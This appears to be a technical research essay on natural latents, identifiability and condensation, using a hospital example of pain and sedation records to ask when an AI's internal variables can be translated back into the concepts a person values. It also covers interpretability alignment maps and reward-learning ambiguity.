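$$\begin{aligned}P[\Lambda'=v\mid\lambda]&=P[f_1(X_1)=v,\;f_2(X_2)=v\mid\lambda]\\&=P[f_1(X_1)=v\mid\lambda]\;P[f_2(X_2)=v\mid\lambda]\\&=P[\Lambda'=v\mid\lambda]^2 .\end{aligned}$$

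The first and third lines use redundancy, and the second uses mediation. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value $v$ has probability 0 or 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1, and $\lambda$ determines which one. In other words, given $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself, and only a constant can be independent of itself.

If Alice's variable is redundant, we can compare it with a variable in Bob's model, even though no single model contains both. Alice's variable is then a function of $X_1$, and Bob can compute that function in his own model even if he has never thought of it. The equation $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ also holds with probability 1 in his model, because he makes the same predictions as Alice.

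The argument needs at least two observables. With only one, a constant would count as a mediator, because there is no second observable to make independent of the first, and a constant determines nothing of interest. With more than two, both conditions only need to hold for some pair.

Information theorists had already proved a stronger version. According to *Generalized Common Informations* (2016), it is enough that once we know $\Lambda$, we can compute nothing further with certainty from either observable alone. The observables need not be independent given $\Lambda$.

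### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

Suppose $\Lambda$ is a natural latent. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so any variable that explains the connection between the observables contains all the information in $\Lambda$. In this sense, $\Lambda$ is the smallest mediator. Because $\Lambda$ is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable and is therefore the largest redundant variable.

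In the gas, the full molecular state of one chunk is a mediator, and it determines the temperature as well as the details of individual molecules. Whether the temperature is above 50 °C is a redundant variable, and the temperature determines it. The temperature would stop being a mediator if we removed any information from it, and it would stop being redundant if we added any molecular detail.

Uniqueness follows because any two natural latents $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ determine each other. Each is both a mediator and redundant, so the conditional entropies $H(\Lambda\mid\Lambda')$ and $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ are both zero. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, concludes that a natural latent is a good Schelling point for communication, meaning an option that two parties would both choose without conferring.

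### Guaranteed translation

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. If her latent is natural, she can be sure, because every mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediator with this guarantee must be natural.

The proof relies on the fact that $X_1$ is itself a mediator: given $X_1$, $X_1$ is constant and so trivially independent of $X_2$. Bob could therefore use $X_1$ as his latent, and then Alice's latent has to be a function of $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$, so her latent has to be a function of each variable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

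Readers of the paper pointed out that the converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable. The guarantee also has to cover every mediator Bob might use. A latent that isn't natural may still translate into one particular Bob's latent, for instance if he uses the same one, but Alice cannot know this in advance.

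The guarantee holds in only one direction, which is the useful one for a person with a wish. If the person's latent is natural and the variables in an AI's model together mediate between the observables, the values of those variables determine the value of the person's latent, even if the person has never thought of any of them.

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell argued that, because a relation that holds with probability 1 still holds after the AI gathers more evidence, the AI could investigate on its own and the person could in principle read off the latent they care about from the AI's model without seeing the observables. The same reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. One example is the pain of the patient who cannot speak and has nothing written on the chart. Neither record determines the pain, so it is not redundant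 and the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

### What "isomorphic" means here

Mathematicians call two things "isomorphic" when they have the same structure, so how strong the claim is depends on which structure they mean. Here the only structure is information. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon, who represented a variable by the way it divides all possible outcomes into groups, one for each value. Two variables that divide the outcomes in the same way are informationally equivalent, even if the groups have different labels.

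The uniqueness theorem therefore determines the groups, their probabilities, and which observations go with each group, but it does not determine any feature of the labels.

The four pain levels alone can be matched one-to-one with the numbers 0 to 3 in 24 ways. One keeps the levels in order, one reverses them, and the other 22 jumble them. For example, a jumbled matching could use 2 for no pain, 0 for mild, 3 for moderate and 1 for severe. An AI that lowered this number one step at a time, from 3 to 0, would take the patient from moderate pain to none, then to severe, then to mild. A continuous elementwise map can at worst reverse the scale.

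Distances between labels are also arbitrary, so averages have no fixed meaning. The average of "none" and "severe" is 1.5 on both the original and jumbled scales, but 1.5 lies between "mild" and "moderate" on the original scale and between "severe" and "none" on the jumbled one.

Natural-latent uniqueness also leaves open how the latent is divided into coordinates, and even how many there are. If pain is 0.25 and sedation is 0.71 on continuous scales, we can interleave their digits to get 0.2751, then separate the digits to recover both values. The single number contains all the information in the pair, but lowering it slightly can change sedation by almost any amount.

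### Checking the patient's two records

For the hospital records, $X_1=(P,S,N_1)$ and $X_2=(P,S,N_2)$, the pair $(P,S)$ of pain and sedation is a natural latent. It is redundant because each record contains both values. It mediates because, given $P$ and $S$, only the noise terms can vary, and they are independent of each other.

We can test other variables in the same way:

| Variable | Mediates? | Redundant? |
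|---|---|---|
| $(P,S)$ | Yes | Yes |
| $P$ alone | No, the records still share $S$ | Yes |
| $P+S$ | No, the records still share 1.34 bits | Yes |
| The whole first record, $(P,S,N_1)$ | Yes | No, $X_2$ does not contain $N_1$ |
| $(3-P,S)$ | Yes | Yes |
| $(P+S,\;P-S)$ | Yes | Yes |
| The single number $4S+P$ | Yes | Yes |

Pain is redundant, so by the theorem every latent that mediates between the records determines it. This rules out the bare total $P+S$. The result is reassuring for the patient, because an AI that can explain how the two records are connected must also have information about the pain.

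But the last three rows of the table are also natural latents, and they are equivalent to $(P,S)$ under the theorem. The first contains the comfort scale, and the second has the misleading total as one of its coordinates. The third, $4S+P$, runs from 0 to 15 and has a different value for each combination of pain and sedation. If an AI lowers it from 4 to 3, the patient goes from no pain and a sedation score of 1 to the worst pain and a sedation score of 0.

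There are sixteen combinations of pain and sedation, and about 21 trillion ways to assign sixteen labels to them. Even if we ignore the labels within each coordinate and the order of the coordinates, there are about 18 billion ways to arrange the sixteen states as a pair of four-valued coordinates. Assuming that the two coordinates are independent wouldn't rule out any of these, because all sixteen states are equally likely in the example, which makes the coordinates independent in every arrangement.

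As with the comfort scale, the right translation map would prevent the harm. The AI can recover the pain level from $4S+P$ by taking the remainder after division by 4. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but doesn't specify which one it is. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about language. Two speakers who attach words to natural latents can be sure that a translation exists, but they still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

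### When a natural latent exists

Redundancy requires a deterministic constraint between the observables, $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$, meaning that some feature of one always equals some feature of the other. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the value of that shared feature. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the observables satisfy such a constraint and are independent given the shared value.

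We can test this without searching through all possible constraints. Chitambar, Fortescue and Hsieh (2015) explain in *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* that any two discrete variables with finitely many values have a largest common function, which is unique up to a relabeling of its values. Every other function that we can compute from either variable alone is a function of this one. A natural latent must be the largest redundant variable, so the largest common function is the only candidate, and we only have to check whether it mediates.

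Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, describe how to find it and check it:

1. Draw a dot for each value of $X_1$ and each value of $X_2$, and connect two dots with a line if the two values can occur together.
2. Find the connected pieces of the drawing. The largest common function is the label of the piece that contains the observed pair.
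3. Within each piece, check whether the probability of every pair is a function of $x_1$ multiplied by a function of $x_2$. If this holds in every piece, the label is a natural latent, and otherwise none exists.

For the hospital records, the drawing has sixteen pieces, one for each combination of pain and sedation scores, because two records can occur together only if both scores match. Within each piece, only the noise varies, and it is independent between the two records. If the second record left out sedation, there would be four pieces, one for each pain level, and pain alone would be the natural latent. The natural latent therefore depends on which observables we compare.

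Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias fail the test. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Then the two matching results each have probability 1/3, and the two mixed results each have probability 1/6. All four results are possible, so the drawing has one piece. If the probabilities were products, multiplying the two matching probabilities would give the same number as multiplying the two mixed ones. The first product is 1/9 and the second is 1/36, so no natural latent exists. The bias does mediate between the flips, but a single flip is too little data to determine it. With two batches of a thousand flips each, both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent.

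Wentworth and Lorell note that if every combination of observations has some positive probability, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent, and then it is a constant. Banerjee gives an example of two variables that share exactly one bit. If we move any amount of probability, however small, onto combinations that were previously impossible, the information in their largest common function falls from one bit to zero. Similarly, if typing errors made every pair of hospital records possible, a patient's records would have no exact natural latent, even at an error rate of one in a million. For real data, we therefore nearly always need the approximate theorems.

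### Latents with added noise

So far, a natural latent has been something that each observable determines. A *stochastic natural latent* meets a weaker condition. It must still mediate, but for redundancy it is enough that

$$P[\Lambda\mid X_1,X_2]=P[\Lambda\mid X_1]=P[\Lambda\mid X_2].$$

Each observable alone must give all the information about $\Lambda$ that the two give together, but this may leave some uncertainty about $\Lambda$.

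Wentworth and Lorell use a thousand flips of a biased coin to show why such latents are not unique. One approximate natural latent is the bias. Another is the bias plus an unrelated die roll, and a third is the bias plus the amount of rain in Honolulu on April 7, 2033. All three contain the same information about the flips, but nobody can work out the die roll from the rainfall.

Adding independent noise to any stochastic natural latent gives another one that is not isomorphic to it. Let $\Lambda$ be a stochastic natural latent, and let $D$ be a noise variable that is independent of $\Lambda$ and both observables. Then $(\Lambda,D)$ still mediates and still meets the weaker redundancy condition, because $D$ and the observables carry no information about each other. But $H(\Lambda,D\mid\Lambda)=H(D)$, which is about 2.58 bits for a fair die, so the two latents are not isomorphic. The stricter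 form of redundancy rules out $(\Lambda,D)$, because neither observable determines $D$.

In the exact case, only noise can be added. *Double Markovity for quantum systems* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) sets out the classical result behind this and then extends it to quantum physics. We group together all the values of $X_1$ that give the same probabilities for $\Lambda$, and do the same for $X_2$. Under the weaker condition, both observables always give the same probabilities for $\Lambda$, so the group containing $X_1$ always matches the group containing $X_2$. This shared group, which we call $J$, is redundant in the strict sense, and once we know it, the observables give no further information about $\Lambda$.

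Since $\Lambda$ mediates and $J$ is redundant, the central theorem implies that $\Lambda$ determines $J$. Whatever else $\Lambda$ contains is independent of the observables given $J$, so $J$ must mediate as well. Every exact stochastic natural latent therefore consists of an ordinary natural latent and some noise, but the approximate case is much harder.

We remove the noise by merging all values of the latent that give the same predictions for the observables. If an AI's latent for the hospital records is $(P,S,D)$, where $D$ is a die roll, then the six values with pain 2 and sedation 1 all predict the same records and become one. This leaves $(P,S)$ up to relabeling. If $D were the rainfall instead, merging would remove it too, even if the patient cared about it, because the records contain no information about rainfall.

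## Comparing the two guarantees on one example

For the two hospital records, natural-latent uniqueness determines pain and sedation only as a pair, $(P,S)$, up to relabeling. An elementwise identifiability theorem recovers each variable separately, but it requires stronger assumptions about the process that generated the data.

| | Elementwise identifiability | Natural-latent uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
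| What we compare the recovered latent with | The true latents behind the data, or those of any other model in the class that fits equally well | The natural latent of any other agent who makes the same predictions about the two observables |
| What we assume | A restricted family of mixing functions and latent distributions, often with extra data such as interventions | An agreed division into two observables, plus mediation and redundancy |
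| What is fixed | The separate coordinates, each a function of one true latent | Which states the latent tells apart, and their probabilities |
| What stays free | The order of the coordinates and the scale of each | The labels, including their order, their spacing and any division into coordinates |

The assumptions also differ in how easy they are to check. Alice can check mediation and redundancy by calculation within her own model, but a researcher who wants to recover true latents has to assume something about how the data really arose.

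### Where the guarantees nearly coincide

Some identifiability theorems also recover latents as a group, without separating them. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies data consisting of several views of one situation, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test of the same patient. Each view is a smooth invertible function of some of the latents, and the latents may influence one another.

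Their method trains one network, called an encoder, for each view. Training rewards the encoders for producing the same output on views of the same patient, so they discard whatever only one view contains. It also rewards them for spreading outputs as widely as possible, so they keep everything the views share. Yao and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, each encoder's output is a smooth invertible function of the shared latents.

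In a continuous version of our example, this recovers $(P,S)$ up to a smooth invertible map, which leaves almost as much freedom as a natural latent does. Smoothness rules out maps such as interleaving the digits of the two values, but still allows replacing $(P,S)$ with $(P+S, P-S)$.

The theorem doesn't require mediation, however. Suppose the stray seconds on the two timestamps are correlated because both clocks run off the same faulty server, though neither timestamp determines the other. The records then share information even once we know pain and sedation, so $(P,S)$ no longer mediates and no exact natural latent exists. The encoders would still recover $(P,S)$, because it is still what both records determine. Instead of mediation, Yao and colleagues have to assume smooth mixing and a latent distribution with positive density almost everywhere. Their simplest theorem also assumes that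 the researcher knows how many latents the views share.

### Counting the relabelings

Natural-latent uniqueness allows all $16!$ relabelings of the sixteen joint states, the 21 trillion counted earlier. If we can only swap the two coordinates and relabel each one separately, there are $2\times24\times24=1{,}152$ relabelings, since each coordinate's four levels can be labeled in 24 ways. If we can only swap the coordinates and reverse each one's scale, there are $2\times2\times2=8$.

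These counts are only an illustration. Most identifiability theorems concern continuous variables, for which every class of relabelings is infinite. For such variables, the 8 is a better guide than the 1,152, because continuous elementwise maps cannot jumble the levels of a scale. The finite count also leaves out stretching, which changes the spacing between levels.

The figure of 1,152 does have an exact meaning for interventions. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study *causal abstractions*, which match the variables of a detailed causal model to a few human concepts. The match must hold under interventions, so setting a block of detailed variables must have the same effect as setting the corresponding concept. They find that the relabelings of the detailed variables that preserve every such match are those that relabel within blocks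 and then reorder the coordinates, as long as we track which coordinates belong to which concept. For two blocks that each consist of one four-valued variable, there are exactly 1,152 of these relabelings.

Their simplest counterexample shows what goes wrong with the others. Reduce pain and sedation to yes or no, written 1 and 0, and describe the patient by

$$Y_1=P\oplus S,\qquad Y_2=S,$$

where $P\oplus S$ is 1 when exactly one of the two is present. This map is one-to-one, so no information is lost. But to set pain to 0, we now have to copy the current value of $Y_2$ into $Y_1$. We can't do it by setting $Y_1$ to a constant, because the right value depends on whether the patient is sedated.

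A relabeling that mixes the blocks has to break at least one causal abstraction, but it may preserve the one a particular user needs. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables and the two concepts $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_3\oplus x_4$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1\oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2\oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks, but the extra $x_3$ cancels when we compute the first concept.

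### Separating pain from sedation without coordinates

We can separate the package without an identifiability theorem, because a natural latent depends on which observables we compare. Suppose the hospital also keeps a pain chart $X_3=(P,N_3)$ and a sedation chart $X_4=(S,N_4)$, each with its own independent noise. The natural latent over $X_1$ and $X_3$ is pain alone, and the one over $X_1$ and $X_4$ is sedation alone. Each can still be relabeled in 24 ways, which leaves $24\times24=576$ possibilities. There is no factor of 2 for swapping them, because we know which chart each latent came from.

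The method of Yao and colleagues also works by finding what each subset of the views shares. They show that one encoder per view is enough to do this for all the subsets at once. In their running example with six latents and four views, two of the latents appear in every view, so comparing what different views share cannot separate those two. Real hospital charts could easily have this problem. If drowsy patients report less pain, the pain chart also contains information about sedation.

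Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, handles many observables at once. Abram Demski explains it with an information desk in *Condensation* (2025). The desk keeps its answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep this pile small for every possible set of questions. In the mathematical version, the questions are observables, the notebooks are latents, and the tags on a latent make up its *scope*. We measure the pile in bits, excluding anything in a notebook that the clerk could work out from notebooks with more tags. The filing is perfect if, for every set of observables, the pile contains exactly as many bits as those observables do.

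*elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through an example in which a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two words on that topic. If we store each word whole, at two bits a word, we read four bits to answer a question about two of them. This is one bit more than the two words jointly contain, because we have stored their topic twice. Suppose we instead store the topic once, with all three words as its scope, and one further bit for each word. We then answer any question about the words by reading exactly as many bits as the relevant words jointly contain.

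Eisenstat proved that the latent at a given scope, together with all the latents at larger scopes containing that scope, carries the same information in any two perfect filings.

With only the two original records, condensation files $P$ and $S$ together at the scope $\{1,2\}$. If we add the pain chart, $P$ moves up to $\{1,2,3\}$ and $S$ stays at $\{1,2\}$. No latent is above $P$, so every other perfect filing must contain pain on its own, up to relabeling. But sedation is recovered only together with pain. Another agent could replace $S$ with the remainder of $P+S$ after division by 4, because that remainder and $P$ together determine $S$. If this second latent keeps four labels, there are 24 ways to label pain and, for each of the four pain levels, 24 ways to label sedation, which gives $24^5$, or about 8 million, combined labelings.

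Adding the sedation chart moves $S$ to the scope $\{1,2,4\}$. Neither scope now contains the other, so condensation recovers both variables separately and the count falls to 576. This result requires pain and sedation to be independent, as they are in the example. If they were correlated, answering a question about the two charts would involve reading some information twice, so this filing would not be perfect. Comparing each chart separately with $X_1$ does not require independence.

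Agreement between natural latents turned out to be a special case of agreement between condensations, as a proof from 2026 established. Take a natural latent $\Lambda$ over $X_1$ and $X_2$, file it at the scope $\{1,2\}$, and file each raw observable at its own scope. A question about both observables then costs

$$H(\Lambda)+H(X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(X_2\mid\Lambda)=H(\Lambda,X_1,X_2)=H(X_1,X_2).$$

The first equality uses mediation and the second uses redundancy. Redundancy also means that a question about one observable requires exactly its own entropy, so the filing is perfect. A second natural latent $\Lambda'$ gives another perfect filing. Since nothing lies above the scope $\{1,2\}$, Eisenstat's theorem implies that $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ determine each other.

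Condensation provides a standard for judging a set of latents but no algorithm for finding them. Kirchner used its score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. On artificial data with known shared latents, one common method, the sparse autoencoder, came 86% of the way to the best possible score. Kirchner did not test whether two high-scoring sets of features agree, which is what matters for translation.

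### The case that shared information is enough

The argument for relying on shared information is that it requires little of the other agent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice models a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Someone searches the network and finds a set of activations that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. Alice then knows that these activations at least approximately encode the die's bias, however strange the rest of the network is. If someone can also estimate the activations from either hundred numbers alone, the activations contain almost nothing else.

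The argument only requires the two agents to agree in their predictions about some pair of observables. It therefore still applies when an AI that helps people has learned from data they never see, as it usually will have.

Two informal arguments also give some reason to expect that the other agent will represent a natural latent explicitly, rather than hold the information only in some scrambled form. First, Wentworth and Lorell expect that a system that predicts one part of the world from another through a limited-capacity channel would tend to use the natural latent as an intermediate step, because it is the smallest mediator. Second, the latent's redundancy makes it useful to a system whose inputs are sometimes unreliable.

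*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a low-level tool and predicts that everyday concepts such as "car" will need structures built from several natural latents.

### The cost of a translation map

The objection is that a translation map can exist and still be too complicated for anyone to find or use. With sixteen states, the map is a table with sixteen entries, which is easy to write out and use. But a patient with a hundred symptoms, each at one of four levels, has $4^{100}$ possible states, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, too many to list in a table. If the list of symptoms is a natural latent, so is any encrypted copy of it, because a one-to-one relabeling preserves both mediation and redundancy. If an identifiability theorem had instead recovered a hundred continuous symptom scales up to an affine map, 10,100 numbers would specify the translation.

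Condensation has the same gap. In Demski's version, the clerk can follow any instructions in the notebooks, and the score doesn't measure how much work that takes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information in a way that takes the work into account. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods that a user is able to run, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that method $f$ assigns to $y$ after seeing $x$. They define

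$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[x](y)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first quantity is the user's average surprise at $Y$ when using the best available method. The second is how much seeing $X$ reduces that surprise, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$). If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is ordinary Shannon information. If it contains only linear predictions with bell-curve errors of fixed size, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is proportional to the share of the variance in $Y$ that a linear predictor can explain.

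For the hospital example, a linear user gets the following information about pain:

| Recovered latent | Shannon information about pain | Variance in pain that a linear predictor explains |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ or $3-P$ | 2 bits | 100% |
| $4S+P$ | 2 bits | 6% |
| $P+S$ | 0.66 bits | 50% |

The number $4S+P$ determines pain exactly, but a linear user would learn more about pain from the misleading total $P+S$. A user who can also take remainders gets all 2 bits from $4S+P$, so the amount of usable information depends on the user as well as on the latent.

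Xu and colleagues use the example of a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. With unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key can recover the text from its encrypted copy, so the two contain the same Shannon information about any question we might ask. But for a reader with realistic computing power, the encrypted copy contains almost no usable information. Decrypting it adds usable information, although processing data can never add Shannon information.

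One latent can also contain usable information about another without the reverse being true. Cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If an AI's latent were such a function of the person's latent, the two would be informationally isomorphic, and translating the person's latent into the AI's would be easy. But to evaluate $v(T(r))$, the AI has to translate its own latent into the person's, which would be infeasible.

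This shows that the uniqueness theorem allows hopeless cases, but not that trained networks are like encrypted files. Evidence from small experiments is more encouraging. In one of Kirchner's tiny language models, a single weighted sum of the activations gave the topic of the three words with perfect accuracy.

Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders separately on the same artificial data and fitted affine maps between their blocks on inputs that both networks had processed. They then made an edit in one network and carried it to the others. In the four networks that received the edits, the normalized squared error against the correct result was at most 0.012. However, the researchers had designed the networks to match the process that generated the data, and they excluded six of the ten candidate recipients that did not reconstruct their inputs well enough.

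### When a translation map can find anything

More powerful translation maps might handle difficult translations, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why a successful match would then mean less.

They tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. To test whether a model implements the algorithm, a researcher fits an invertible *alignment map*, which re-expresses the model's activations in new coordinates. Some of those coordinates are reserved for the intermediate variable. The researcher then runs the model on two sentences, copies the reserved coordinates from one run into the other, and maps the result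 back to activations. The test succeeds if the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, such a match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer of the network retains all the information in the input and can still lead to every possible output.

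In the experiments, an eight-layer non-linear alignment map achieved a nearly perfect match at every stage of a 410-million-parameter language model's training, including before training began, when the model's weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, so the match did not require a network that could do the task.

The natural-latent theorem has a similar weakness. An untrained network that retains everything in the first hospital record is trivially a mediator, just as the record itself is. Its activations therefore determine pain and sedation, although it has learned nothing about either. A translation map is no evidence that a network has the concept, because the map may do all the computation needed to recover it.

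The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss concepts a network represents in some other way, but if we allow any map, we can find every concept in every network. We have no principled way to choose a restriction between the two. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more successful as the model became more capable, which suggests that they captured something real. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they share this intuition but cannot justify it formally.

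For the patient, it may not matter whether the AI's network or the translation map does the computation, as long as the translation is right in new cases. The alignment maps did well on new sentences with familar names, but failed on sentences with names absent from training. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

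Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then turn "is" into "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. They also found such false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

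The same could happen on the ward. An AI might have one direction that tracks pain but has no effect on the opioid dose, and another that controls the dose. A linear map that combined the two would pass the test for a pain variable that controls the dose, even if the AI ignored pain when choosing it.

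## Testing whether an ambiguity changes what is valued

How much a leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the latent will be used, so we have to test each ambiguity against a particular use. An AI that only has to notice when a patient's pain changes can work with either the pain scale $P$ or the comfort scale $3-P$, but an AI that has to lower the pain needs to know which scale it has.

### When an ambiguity is harmless

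Researchers in reward learning face the same problem. They try to infer a *reward function*, which scores each step of what happens, from a person's behavior or comparisons between outcomes. Usually many reward functions fit the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) count an ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same result in that use.

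Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be the result someone wants to compute from it, such as the best way to act. A learner who sees the data from the true reward function may settle on any other that would produce the same data. The data are good enough for the use if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

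We can also state this condition in terms of partitions. The *invariance partition* of $f$ groups together reward functions that produce the same data, and the invariance partition of $g$ groups together those that give the same result. One partition *refines* another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. An ambiguity is harmless exactly when the invariance partition of $f$ refines that of $g$.

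This works for latents too. Suppose a recovered coordinate might be $P$, $10P$, $3-P$ or the sedation level $S$:

| Evidence or use | Candidates grouped together |
|---|---|
| Evidence: the two records alone | $\{P,\,10P,\,3-P,\,S\}$ |
| Evidence: the records and a pain chart with an unlabeled scale | $\{P,\,10P,\,3-P\}$, $\{S\}$ |
| Use: notice when pain changes | $\{P,\,10P,\,3-P\}$, $\{S\}$ |
| Use: lower the pain | $\{P,\,10P\}$, $\{3-P\}$, $\{S\}$ |

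The records alone are too ambiguous for either use. With the pain chart, they are good enough for noticing changes but not for lowering the pain, because $P$ and $3-P$ remain in one group.

Skalse and colleagues draw two practical consequences. First, anything we compute from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so if the data are too ambiguous for a use, analyzing them differently won't help. Second, two sources together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone if neither source's partition refines the other's. For example, one source might separate pain from sedation without giving the direction of either scale, while another might give the directions without showing which scale is which.

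### The same criterion for states, networks and world models

*Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the criterion to states of the world, grouping states that produce the same distribution of observations. A task assigns a correct answer to each state, and the observations can determine that answer if and only if all states in each group have the same answer. Jiao and colleagues describe this as a standard mathematical fact. They add a diagnostic use for it, distinguishing information that was never in the observations from information that a network has lost or a learner has failed to use.

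Different tasks can then tolerate different classes of ambiguity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay on what research into the insides of neural networks can claim, propose a minimum for three tasks:

- Sorting inputs into two classes needs recovery only up to an affine map, which keeps a straight boundary straight.
- Steering a network's behavior may need only the right block of latents.
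- Editing a single piece of a network's knowledge needs each latent separately.

They offer these as a starting point, and ask which classes are enough in practice.

Their entry for sorting omits a condition, which is that the affine ambiguity is harmless only for a classifier that someone fits after the latents have been recovered. Suppose the recovered coordinates are $y_1=P+S$ and $y_2=P-S$, where $P$ is pain and $S$ is sedation, and a nurse wants an alarm when pain is at least 2. The correct rule is still linear, $y_1+y_2\ge4$, but someone needs labeled examples to find it. If the nurse instead applies the old threshold to $y_1$, the alarm goes off for a patient with no pain and a sedation score of 2.

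Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, bring in the value function directly. A world model, in their sense, includes latents, actions, predictions of what each action will do, and a utility function. They argue that exact recovery of all this is rarely the right goal. Two models of a table with a red and a blue block may store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical decisions. If $m$ maps the states of one model to those of the other, they require the utilities to satisfy

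$$\tilde U(a,m(s))=U(a,s)$$

for every action $a$ and state $s$. The goal they recommend is the weakest equivalence that preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision.

For someone who holds a recovered latent and wants to act on a person's wish, the criterion comes down to three steps:

1. Check that the value function is a function of the recovered latent, so that nothing the person cares about has been dropped.
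2. If a translation map is known, use it to carry the value function over. Every one-to-one relabeling is then harmless.
3. If an AI instead follows a rule written on the recovered coordinates, work out which maps leave its choices unchanged, and compare them with the maps that the theorem leaves open.

### Checking that nothing needed has been dropped

The value function is a function of the recovered latent if any two states with the same recovered value are equally good for the person. The total $P+S$ fails this test for the patient who wants less pain, because a total of 2 could mean pain 0, 1 or 2.

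The total takes seven values, and for each one an AI can guess one of the states that produce it. Since the sixteen states are equally likely, the best possible guess at the pain level is right 7 times out of 16. Reading the same total again doesn't help because, as Jiao and colleagues prove, two states that produce the same distribution of observations still do so after any number of independent repetitions. A different kind of observation can help. For example, a sedation chart would reveal the pain level, because subtracting $S$ from the total gives $P$.

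Whether a latent passes the test depends on what the person values. A patient who minds pain and sedation equally has the value function $-P-S$, so a latent that records only the total $P+S$ passes. For a patient who only wants the pain to stay below 2, a single bit recording whether $P<2$ is enough, although it drops half the information about the pain level.

Recovering every latent may therefore be unnecessary. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm, which needs the positions of an object and its own gripper but not the lighting. They prove that, under their conditions, a model can separate the latents relevant to a task from the irrelevant ones without interventions and without assuming a particular form for the mixing function. This approach suits a fixed task, but people's wishes change. If an AI keeps only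 what the first patient needs now, it will have no information about drowsiness when that patient starts to mind it.

If this step fails, no translation map can fix the problem. A recovered latent that leaves only a little doubt about the value may still be usable, depending on how harmful the errors would be.

### Carrying the value function over

Economists call a value function a *utility function* when it guides choices between uncertain outcomes, so we write it as $U$ from here on. Let $x$ be a state in the person's own variables, and let $y=m(x)$ be the recovered value, where $m$ is one-to-one. Let $t$ be the translation map, which turns $y$ back into $x$. The AI can then use

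$$U'(y)=U(t(y)).$$

Substituting $y=m(x)$ gives

$$U'(m(x))=U(t(m(x)))=U(x).$$

Every state keeps its value, so every gamble keeps its expected value and the AI makes the same choices as it would with the person's own variables.

For the single number $y=4S+P$, $U'(y)$ is minus the remainder when $y$ is divided by 4. This gives $U'(4)=0$ and $U'(3)=-3$, so the AI no longer moves the patient from 4 to 3. The same substitution works for all 21 trillion relabelings of the sixteen states and, on continuous scales, for the map that interleaves the digits of pain and sedation.

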